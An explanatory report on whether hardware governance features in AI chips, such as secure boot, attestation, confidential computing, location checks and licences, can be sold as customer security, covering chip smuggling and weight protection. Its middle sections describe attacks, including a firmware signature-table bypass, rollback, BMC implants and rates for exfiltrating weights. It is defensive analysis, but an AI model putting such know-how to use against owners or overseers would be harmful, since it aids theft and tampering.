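# Selling governance features in AI chips as customer security

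## The argument and the parties it concerns

A governance feature in an AI chip is a function, in the silicon, firmware or software, that lets someone other than the chip's owner verify or limit how or where the chip runs. Several of the features researchers have proposed closely resemble features that protect the people who buy and rent the chips. For example, a report of which firmware a chip is running is useful both to a government and to a customer who fears tampering. This resemblance is the basis for a strategic argument that selling the features as security would make governance easier to introduce than if a government had to impose it on a reluctant industry.

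### Chips, weights, firmware and export controls

AI accelerators are processors that do the arithmetic behind training and running AI models, mostly multiplication of large matrices. Nvidia's data center graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Accelerators interest policymakers because they are harder to copy than data and algorithms, and because a handful of companies control the supply. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of the world's chip output as of 2023, so a rule for these chips need not affect many others.

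Training a model produces its weights, which RAND, a research organization, defines as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Someone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Theft is also a safety concern because stolen weights can give the thief a permanently unconstrained copy of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that prompts do not give users such a copy, though they may get a model to behave badly for a while.

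Firmware is the software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It runs beneath the operating system and anything a customer installs, so malicious firmware can undermine every protection above it.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers have still moved a great many of them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025 alone. Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

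Diversion means moving chips to a forbidden place or user, often with the buyer's knowledge. Chip theft means taking chips from an owner against the owner's will. The two are easy to confuse because both put chips in the wrong hands, but a robbed owner wants the authorities to find the chips, while an owner who is smuggling them does not.

### The parties

Suppose a Canadian company with a valuable medical AI model rents four hundred Nvidia chips from a cloud company in Malaysia. Nvidia is the chipmaker, which designs the chips and signs their firmware. The cloud company is the owner because it bought the chips, and the operator because its own staff run the machines, though it could have hired another firm to run them. The Canadian developer is the tenant. The regulator is the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. In other arrangements, one party may fill more of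 these roles. For example, a large AI company with its own data center may be owner, operator and user at once.

The tenant must put its weights on machines it will never see. Encrypting the files in storage and in transit doesn't protect them while the model is running, because running it requires access to the unencrypted weights. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, writes in a paper on confidential inference that the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, the data's owner wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret, and neither wants to have to trust the other parties to the computation.

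The cloud company, by contrast, wants to prevent theft of its chips and needs to know that the hardware it installs is genuine. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, a presentation listed by the US standards agency NIST, speakers from Google and Microsoft explained that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic because customers rely on it for confidentiality and integrity (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026).

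The Commerce Department wants to know whether the four hundred chips are still in Malaysia. It may also want to know who the tenant really is, because some Chinese firms rent computing power abroad rather than buy chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this practice as the background to the department's November 17, 2026 announcement that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Neither question concerns the Canadian developer, whose weights would be just as safe if the cloud company secretly sold a different rack of chips to a smuggler.

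A customer-facing guarantee is a promise to the owner or tenant that their property, data or models are protected. A regulator-facing guarantee is a promise to a public authority that holds even if the owner tries to defeat it. The relying party is whoever acts on a report from the chip, whether tenant, owner, chipmaker or regulator.

### Five features

Five features matter most to the argument:

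- Secure boot checks the firmware at start-up and lets the chip run it only if it carries a signature from an accepted key.
- Attestation produces a report, which a key inside the chip signs, stating which device it is and what firmware and settings it runs.
- Confidential computing uses isolation and encryption in hardware to keep data hidden from the machine's operator while the chip works on it.
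- Location verification gives evidence of where a chip is, often by timing its reply to a trusted server and computing the greatest distance it could be from that server.
- An operating licence is a renewable digital permission without which the chip slows down or stops.

Customers can already buy the first three for their own protection. The last two come mainly from the governance literature, although O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock functions on chips they already have.

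### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Governance and customer security use the same mechanisms.
2. Those mechanisms stop threats that customers face.
3. Customers value this enough to accept or pay for them.
4. Serving governance as well does not spoil the customer's protection.

If all four are true, then selling the features as security lowers the cost of adopting governance.

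The first premise has considerable support at the level of components. In the location scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a landmark server sends the chip a challenge, measures the delay, and checks that the reply is signed with a private key unique to that chip. Attestation uses the same signature check. If an owner could copy the key from a chip in Malaysia to another device, the landmark server would be timing the wrong machine, and a tenant's attestation report would be worthless. Operating licences are similarly close to secure boot. The licence provider signs each licence with a private key, the chip holds the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot alter, and the chip reduces its performance or shuts down without a valid licence. Secure boot checks firmware in much the same way, but a chip with unauthorized firmware does not start at all.

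Shared components do not establish the second premise. A location check could reuse every part of the attestation system and still do little for a customer whose chips nobody is trying to steal. "Customer" can also refer to two different parties. In the Malaysian case, confidential computing protects the tenant from the operator, the company that bought the chips.

This complicates the third premise, because the cloud company pays for protection that benefits the developer. It might recover the money by charging more for secure machines, but whether it can depends on the market rather than the engineering. Saying that customers will pay for a feature is also a much stronger claim than saying that they will accept it. A customer who merely tolerates a feature makes it politically easier to introduce, while one who pays for it also helps fund the research, testing and hardware. Either way,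 the features have drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a tamper-proof enclosure can keep staff from repairing a faulty chip, and that even a low rate of false alarms per chip could disrupt training on a cluster of thousands.

The fourth premise is about control. A licence that makes a stolen chip useless to a thief can also make a lawfully bought chip useless to its owner, if the licence provider declines to renew it. CNAS's December 2024 paper illustrates the range of possibilities with two older devices. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which helps to deter theft. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, purported to improve security but worked against the customer's interests, because it contained a back door through which officials could reach private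 data.

The argument need not hold for all five features or all customers. It could succeed for secure boot but fail for operating licences, or work for tenants but not for owners. It matters most while adoption is voluntary. Customers' consent would count for less if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, which The Standard reports would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors.

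### Where the argument comes from

The observation that hardware can serve both security and governance predates the export controls. It appears in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. The report says hardware mechanisms could provide greater assurance about the privacy and security of AI systems and help an organization substantiate its claims about how it uses its computing power.

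CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, gave a fuller policy version of the argument. Their most immediate application was enforcing export controls. They pointed out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary functions, and gave commercial examples: the iPhone blocks unauthorized applications, Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and many multiplayer games work with a security module that helps prevent cheating. Only the Google example plainly shows an owner protecting its own property. The other two at least partly restrict the person holding the device, so they are decent evidence that buyers will accept hardware restrictions but weaker evidence that those restrictions protect them.

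The January report also sketched a design in which the first premise is almost literally true. A hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip would check that the firmware and any applicable licence were valid and up to date, and would block the chip if either check failed. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. They proposed that the Commerce Department motivate chipmakers to do the work by promising access to export markets in return for a specified set of features.

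The December 2024 paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri states the overlap most directly. It notes that leading AI developers had expressed a need for better physical security and confidential computing to protect their models and algorithms. Research in those areas would also serve governance mechanisms, it says, because "much of the threat model is the same." A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what means and for what purpose. This claim about research is quite plausible, since money spent on hardening a chip against people who want to steal weights should also help against people who want to defeat a governance feature. But it doesn't follow that the finished product gives a customer and a regulator the same protection, and "much" implies that some of the threat model is different.

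CNAS's December paper also cites an estimate that software-only location verification would take less than $1 million of investment, and suggests that Nvidia's attestation interface for its H100 chip might already contain the core function. But the commercial incentive it recommends again comes from the government. Exporters selling to countries such as the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam would face a presumption of approval if their chips had secure location verification, and a presumption of denial if they didn't. That could persuade a chipmaker even if no customer cared about the security of the feature.

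Customer demand plays a larger part in a 2025 essay on hardware-based verification by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank. The essay draws on *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes sealing an AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would verify, and could optionally enforce, claims about the chip's use. The device could also verify its approximate location and encrypt model weights before they leave it, possibly so that only specific other devices could decrypt them. IFP says developers, data center providers and their customers all have an immediate use for such verification. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because sellers could not prove how far a car had traveled. The comparison is a good one, partly because it points to a condition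 it doesn't mention, that an odometer reassures a buyer only if the seller can't wind it back.

The same essay casts doubt on the third premise. IFP thinks market participants are unlikely to develop the technology on their own, and even less likely to do so in time for the current wave of data center construction. It therefore calls for a three-year program of around $30 million, ideally with public backing. The two positions are compatible if, perhaps, everyone would welcome the technology but no single firm would profit enough from building it. But that falls short of customers paying for governance by buying security.

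Later work has extended the argument. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks inside each accelerator, and presents this single mechanism as a way to address both chip theft and chip diversion. *AI Security Priorities* begins with the customer's interest in hardware that protects a developer's weights, and adds that this kind of custody over the weights could support international agreements on how countries deploy their models.

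Critics have two main objections. The first is that the regulator may suspect the customer, in which case governance requires what O'Gara and colleagues call "a different kind of threat model, in which the users themselves could be attackers." The second is that a feature customers accept as protection may be used to supervise them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, began as a tool for managing data centers and has reportedly become a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

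## Secure boot and attestation against tampered firmware

Secure boot and attestation help a customer only if someone might plausibly alter the firmware on the customer's machines. Attackers have altered firmware on ordinary servers, and weaker evidence suggests they might do the same to AI hardware.

### Firmware attacks on servers and AI machines

Most known cases involve the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets staff restart the machine, open a console and replace firmware remotely. A BMC runs below the operating system, where the server's security software can't monitor it.

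The clearest case of altered firmware is iLOBleed, malware that an unknown attacker hid in the management controllers of HPE servers. The security company Amnpardaz investigated several incidents from 2020 onward, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The attacker disguised the malware as a firmware module, and it survived when victims reinstalled their operating systems.

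Renting servers also gives attackers a way to tamper with firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, demonstrated an attack on bare-metal clouds, where each tenant gets a whole physical server. As Eclypsium recounts in *A Historic First*, an attacker could plant BMC firmware that stayed on the server when the next tenant arrived. The demonstration didn't involve AI hardware, but many AI developers rent servers in the same way.

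In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw for the first time to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw was in MegaRAC, management software that more than a dozen server makers use, and it let an attacker take control remotely without a password. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* lists the HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU AI server, as affected. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, doesn't name any victims, so it is unclear whether anyone used the flaw against AI machines.

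Other flaws were in Nvidia's own products. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes one in the Hopper HGX, a system of eight GPUs with its own management controller. Someone with administrator access to the server's BMC could take over this controller, run code and tamper with data. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council covers the same flaw and a second one, in the GPU's firmware, that let an attacker with only a tenant's access write to settings that tenants should not be able to change.

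Some operators also leave their BMCs exposed to the public internet. *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 exposed BMCs. About two-thirds would send a hash of the password to anyone who asked, and an attacker can use the hash to test guesses offline. The researchers recovered the passwords of two BMCs belonging to an American company that rents out GPU servers. They went no further and told the company, which closed the exposure. In August HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, disclosed 123 BMC flaws across eight vendors. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password.

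These AI cases show that GPU servers have much the same weaknesses as the ordinary servers on which investigators found malicious firmware, and that attackers can sometimes get enough access to install it. No one found malicious firmware on a machine in any of the AI cases.

### Secure boot

A compromised machine can't be relied on to report that it is compromised, so the checks have to start with something an attacker can't change, called the root of trust. *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (Google, 2025) describes Google's root of trust as a small dedicated microcontroller from which a chain of trust extends to the rest of the machine. The manufacturer typically fixes the first code the chip runs, along with the vendor's public key or a fingerprint of that key, so that nobody can rewrite them later.

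When the vendor releases firmware, it computes a hash of the file, a short number that works as a fingerprint, and signs the hash with its private key. At start-up, the root of trust recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If it matches, the first stage of firmware runs and checks the next stage in the same way.

A signature check is only as good as the code that decides which bytes to check. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how such a check failed in BMCs from Supermicro, a large server maker. Each firmware image contained a table listing the regions that the signature covered. Researchers at Binarly, the security company where Ivanov works, wrote their own table, moved the genuine code to an unused part of the image and put custom code in its place. The BMC then checked the genuine bytes, found a valid signature and ran the custom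 ones. On one board, the attack worked even with the root-of-trust feature switched on. Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of fixes, the last in January 2026, to stop it.

Old firmware also has a valid signature, so an attacker who can't forge one may reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this, usually by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. Supermicro's latest fix has a similar effect, though more by accident, because its new rules reject the memory layout that older images use. Ivanov points out that the company still signs with the same key, and he recommends replacing it.

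### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot decides what may run, but it doesn't tell anyone outside the machine what did run. Measured boot creates a record for that purpose. Before each stage of firmware starts, the stage before it computes the new stage's hash and folds the result into a running value:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Fᵢ))

Here Fᵢ is the firmware at stage i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and Mᵢ is the measurement so far. Because each new stage is measured before it runs, malicious code cannot keep itself out of the record.

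A toy version of the check shows why changing a single byte makes firmware fail it. Suppose the chip keeps a running value that starts at zero. For each byte of firmware, it multiplies the value by 31, adds the byte, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The bootloader is the bytes 12 and 7, the main firmware is 25 and 40, and the microcode is 9 and 18. An attacker changes the 40 to 41.

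| Running value after | Genuine firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 379 | 379 |
| Main firmware | 132 | 133 |
| Microcode | 530 | 494 |

The verifier fails the machine because it receives 494 instead of 530, even though the attacker didn't change the microcode. An attacker could easily get around this toy rule by changing the main firmware to 24 and 71, which also gives 132. Real hash functions such as SHA-384 prevent this, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

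Attestation lets someone else check the record. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, so that a tampered machine can't pass by resending an old report from before the tampering. The chip adds the nonce to its measurements and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then checks that the vendor issued a certificate for that key, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurements match the reference values for approved firmware.

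The verifier must also be able to use the attestation result to grant or withhold something, such as the keys to a model's weights. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs the results in a place nobody checks.

### Nvidia's version

Nvidia's published process for Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, follows these steps closely. As Nvidia describes it, an agent on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates on the device that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent sends this evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with Reference Integrity Manifests (files of expected values that Nvidia generates for each new firmware or driver version) and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs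 daily or on demand.

According to Nvidia, the measurements cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state at start-up and during operation, the microcode that the driver loads, and some proprietary signed data. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the checks behind a result, including the nonce, the signatures on the report and the manifests, and whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled. Nvidia keeps the measurements in numbered slots rather than combining them into one value, so the verifier can identify which ones failed to match.

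Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The limit is in the product, since Hopper chips can also produce attestation evidence. Confident Security, an AI inference company, wrote its own software to collect this evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and announced it in *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*. Nvidia offers similar attestation for its recent network cards and for the switches that connect GPUs, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

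Customers can run the verifier only partly without Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does the comparison on the customer's own machine but still contacts Nvidia for the manifests and a list of revoked certificates. A more independent version, Trust Outpost, keeps copies of both on the customer's premises and suits sites with no internet connection. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, customers need an agreement with the company to get it. Nvidia's terms (2025) permit use of the free attestation services for internal testing, development and research, but not for production.

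Outside verifiers don't remove the dependence on Nvidia either. Intel runs its own verification service, but in the main arrangement that Intel's *GPU attestation* describes, Nvidia's service still checks the GPU. Confident Security's software also sends its evidence to Nvidia. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* explains that anyone can download the manifests, so a determined customer could write a separate program to do the comparison, but the expected values would still come from Nvidia.

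Nvidia collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its remote service. It uses them to provide the service, for security and for troubleshooting, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. Together they form a crude record of where each chip connects from.

### What a pass proves

Passing the attestation check is good evidence that the device is a genuine Nvidia GPU, that it produced its report recently, and that its firmware matches a version Nvidia released. This helps protect owners against counterfeit parts and tenants against GPUs that somebody has modified.

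Most of the attacks described above went through the BMC, which isn't among the components that Nvidia lists for GPU attestation. An implant like iLOBleed on a GPU server could leave every GPU measurement unchanged. Catching it would require a root of trust for the BMC and an attestation report that covers the BMC's firmware. Trustworthy GPU firmware still limits what an attacker who takes over the BMC can do to the GPU, but passing GPU attestation doesn't show that the whole server is free of tampering.

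The check also doesn't cover part of Nvidia's own software. A developer on Nvidia's forum loaded a modified version of the kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, and attestation still passed. According to a reply in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. Customers have to verify the driver separately through the server's main processor.

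Approved firmware can also have flaws. The GPU firmware flaw in the UAE advisory was in code that Nvidia had released. A vulnerable release matches its manifest, so it can keep passing attestation until Nvidia revokes the manifest or the relying party requires a newer version.

A pass is also meaningful only if the vendor is honest. Nvidia writes the firmware, signs it, publishes the expected values and usually runs the verifier. If Nvidia signed malicious firmware, by choice or under government orders, every check would succeed. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about cloud companies, that if a state compels a provider to deploy a compromised build, an opaque hash of that build is worthless to the customer. It recommends that independent auditors review the software, or that vendors publish it along with a public log of every release. Such a log prevents an operator from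 quietly deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterward, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. Dependence on the vendor weakens the sales pitch abroad. A customer in Malaysia whose main worry is the US government gets very little assurance from a report in which an American company checks its own firmware.

A regulator learns almost nothing about what a chip is doing from a passed attestation check. A GPU running a hospital's diagnostic model and one training a model for a forbidden user could return the same result.

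### What the owner gives up

Secure boot that runs only firmware signed by the vendor blocks changes by the chip's owner as well as by attackers. An owner might have good reasons to install other firmware, such as fixing a flaw before the vendor does or keeping old chips useful after support ends.

Inspection is difficult too. The developer on Nvidia's forum asked whether there was any way to reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU. The reply gave the source of the measurements but no such method. An owner can therefore confirm that the measurements match Nvidia's but cannot connect them to code the owner has read.

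Attestation could also work on a chip that runs whatever firmware its owner chooses. The chip would report its measurements accurately, and each relying party would decide what to accept. A university could then experiment with its own firmware, while a cloud company whose tenants insisted on Nvidia's could prove that it used Nvidia's. The lockout comes from the secure boot policy, which a regulator would probably want to keep because an owner who can replace the firmware can also remove a location check or a licence check.

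These checks can also fail hardware that has nothing wrong with it. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars. It adds that large AI supercomputers need almost every component to work, so widespread failures would leave the whole machine idle. Owners can justify scrapping machines that fail only if nearly all failures reflect real problems, which the group concedes will be hard to achieve.

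### Whether buyers want it without a mandate

The largest buyers clearly want chips they can verify. Google and Microsoft gave a presentation called "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon" at NIST's January 2026 workshop. According to Andersen and colleagues, one of its key points was that cloud providers can't verify their hardware on their own. They need chipmakers to give each chip an identity and supply evidence that buyers can check on delivery. GlobalPlatform's *Semiconductor Supply Chain Traceability at NIST* (2026) adds that industry participants had already made traceability their top goal, both for the coming year and for 2028–2029. IBM, HP and carmakers such as Volkswagen also presented, so the interest goes well beyond AI. The government was involved too, since NIST is a government agency and the Department of Homeland Security also presented, but nobody was ordered to buy anything.

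Caliptra is stronger evidence because the companies had to do engineering work to create it. It is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into data center chips, including processors, GPUs and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it, according to CHIPS Alliance (2022), the industry consortium that hosts the project. The founders publish the specification, the hardware design and the firmware. *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists consistency and transparency among the project's goals. Customers can therefore inspect the part that everything else depends on, although the rest of a GPU's firmware may remain closed.

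Google and Microsoft buy enormous quantities of chips and seem to have used that buying power to press suppliers for better firmware security. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, based on conversations with engineers at a 2022 industry conference, that the two companies would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the compute, networking, and memory and storage controller chips they bought for their data centers. The prediction did not rest on a published purchasing rule. Work on Caliptra has continued, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. Google has also spent six years working with outside developers on OpenTitan, its separate open-source root of trust, and began production in 2025 for use in its own products.

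This supports the third premise, that customers value the protection enough to accept or pay for it, more firmly than anything in the governance literature does. But the buyers want evidence they can check themselves, and nothing in Caliptra or the NIST presentation suggests they want to send it to a regulator. They are also unusually capable. Lava found 2,340 exposed BMC logins where a named account had a password from a public word list. Operators who haven't changed a guessable password seem unlikely to pay extra for attestation, though they might accept it if it came with the hardware.

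## Confidential computing against theft of model weights

With confidential computing, a developer sends a model's weights to the cloud company encrypted, and a machine receives the key only after proving, through attestation, which chips and which program will use it. Of the five features, this one has the clearest customer, because developers spend so much on the weights it protects. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

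### Routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, based on published evidence and interviews with more than thirty experts. For a developer that rents its machines, most of these methods amount to one of six routes:

- Stolen credentials: the thief logs in with an authorized person's password or access token.
- A compromised host: malware in the operating system, the BMC or the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among tenants) reads the weights from memory.
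- A dishonest operator: the cloud company's staff read the weights using access they already have.
- Insiders: the developer's own employees copy weights that their jobs let them reach.
- Network exfiltration: the thief intercepts the weights in transit, or sends them out from a machine that holds them.
- Physical access: the thief removes a drive, plugs in a device or probes the hardware.

RAND's list also includes copying a model through its ordinary interface, for example by training an imitation on its answers.

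Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world, according to RAND, though mostly to steal things other than model weights. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the vendor had patched the flaw. RAND counts only one case, arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A 2025 IBM survey cited by VentureBeat found that 13% of organizations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, but that figure doesn't separate weight theft from other breaches.

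Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. The public record probably understates the problem, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, a developer who buys protection today is mostly guarding against thefts that security experts expect rather than thefts that have happened to its competitors.

RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Confidential computing first appears at level four, which should withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists RAND's conditions for using it at levels four and five. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must be created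 and kept inside it, and the program that handles the weights must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Take the Canadian company that rents four hundred Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Following the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it could place its medical model there in six steps:

1. In Canada, the company encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a program that holds keys and releases them under set rules. It can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary Malaysian cloud storage.
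2. The cloud company starts the company's inference program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the operating system and hypervisor can't read. The program contains no secrets yet.
3. The processor and the GPUs produce signed attestation reports. The program also creates a temporary pair of keys, and the processor's report includes the public one.
4. The key service checks the reports against its list of approved hardware, firmware and programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to Malaysia.
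5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and loads them.
6. While the model runs, the hardware keeps the operator out of the processor's protected memory and the GPU's, and encrypts what passes between them.

The temporary key in steps 3 and 4 ensures that only the program inside the TEE can open the key service's answer. The operator's own software carries every message between the TEE and the outside world, so if the answer were sent in readable form, the operator could forward a genuine report and keep the key that came back.

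The protection in step 6 varies across the machine. Intel's and Nvidia's systems encrypt the processor's protected memory and the link to the GPU. But they protect the GPU's own memory with access controls that block outside reads, not with encryption (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). This keeps the GPU fast but leaves the weights unencrypted in its memory while the model is running.

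### Which routes it closes

| Route | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised host | Blocked | Malware outside the TEE finds only encrypted data |
| Dishonest operator, using software | Blocked | Administrators have no more access than the malware |
| Stolen credentials | Made harder | A login to the server no longer suffices, but a login that can change the key service's rules does |
| Network exfiltration | Made harder | Intercepted files are unreadable, but an approved program can still send out what it has decrypted |
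| Physical access | Made harder | Stolen drives are useless, but the thief can attack the chips themselves |
| Insiders at the developer | Untouched | They can copy the weights before encryption |
| Imitation through queries | Untouched | The thief needs only the model's answers |

"Blocked" holds only if the hardware and the TEE have no exploitable flaws, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic spend several pages on flaws they might have. Even so, the first two rows are a considerable gain for the Canadian company. GPU attestation would miss a BMC implant such as iLOBleed. The implant could shut the server down but shouldn't be able to read the weights, because the TEE is designed to protect them even from an attacker who controls everything outside it.

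The second row matters more abroad. RAND's assessments of state attackers mostly assume a foreign government working in secret, but RAND warns that an organization has much more trouble defending itself where the local intelligence services use the power of the state. If the Malaysian authorities ordered the cloud company to hand over the model, the company could give them an encrypted file. But the authorities could also take the machines, and it is harder to protect a model from an attacker who holds the hardware.

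Insiders are the biggest gap in the table, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. A developer could narrow the gap by training the model inside a TEE and encrypting the weights there, so that its own staff never have direct access to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for models that need level four or five, though their design covers only inference. Confidential computing also gives less protection to a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that training methods and design know-how can't be isolated in one digital file, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

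### Who controls the key, and what the program does with it

Attestation protects model weights only if the weights are encrypted and a key service withholds the decryption key when a check fails. The protection therefore depends on who can change the key service's rules. If the Canadian company left an unencrypted copy on the Malaysian server, the operator could copy the file even if the chips passed every check.

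Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But the cloud company could then bypass the rules, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account. In the paper's example on Amazon's cloud, a thief with such an account finds the encrypted weights, edits one policy to grant himself access, and decrypts them without touching a TEE. The second option is a machine that belongs to the developer. This removes the cloud company's control, but the developer then has the difficult job of building a secure key service and checking the reports correctly. The third is to run the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it. RAND's top two levels effectively require this option, but it is awkward to build because some TEEs have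 no permanent storage.

The list of approved programs also needs updating, because an old program with a known flaw can keep passing attestation, just as old firmware can. If the Canadian company replaces its inference program but leaves the flawed version 1 on the list, the operator can restart version 1, let it receive the key, and then exploit the flaw.

An approved program can also leak weights before anyone knows it has a flaw. The program must decrypt the weights to do its job and communicate with the outside world to receive questions and send answers, so an attacker who takes control of it while it runs can do both. The attestation report won't reveal this, because it records what the machine loaded at launch, and exploiting a bug later doesn't change that measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many places where such a bug could occur, including the code that parses incoming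 data, the Linux kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch.

They recommend keeping the program small, generic and open to inspection by every party. Inspecting the source code isn't enough if only one party compiles it, because that party could add something during compilation. Their strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which the developer and the cloud company each compile the same source and confirm that they get identical files. This would catch a back door hidden in the compiled program, but not a mistake in the source that both sides overlooked.

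### Limiting what can leave

A limit on outgoing data works even when an attacker has taken over the program, because weights are far larger than the answers a model gives. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate among its level-four measures.

Limiting how much data can leave a server could greatly slow the theft of model weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200 chips. With confidential computing on, the server produced about 5,700 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 23 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token. The model's weights, at four bits per parameter, take up about 114 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry out in 15 minutes. If the connection were limited to the 23 kilobytes per second that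 the answers need, the same theft would take 58 days and use all the permitted data, so the server couldn't answer anyone during that time.

However, the Canadian company's four hundred chips fill fifty such servers. If each leaked a different fiftieth of the file, the theft would take 28 hours. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid notice would need about four months. The limit therefore has to cover the whole site, and it works best alongside monitoring that would detect strange output within days. Compressing the weights would shorten all these times.

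RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group for a service that returns text, but less so for training or for models that produce video, where legitimate traffic is much heavier.

In a rented data center, the operator usually runs the network equipment that would enforce the limit. The limit would then protect the tenant from outside hackers but not from the operator, who could lift it. Protecting against both would require enforcing the limit in hardware whose settings the tenant can check.

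### What the protection costs to run

For a tenant with 400 chips, a 3% slowdown is equivalent to losing 12 chips, and a 35% slowdown to losing 140. Slowdowns measured on Blackwell, Nvidia's chip generation before Rubin, span this whole range. People at Confidential.ai and Phala, two confidential computing companies, took the measurements, so the results are independent of Nvidia but not of the industry.

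| Chips | Model | Workload | Speed lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | Answering, unmodified software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
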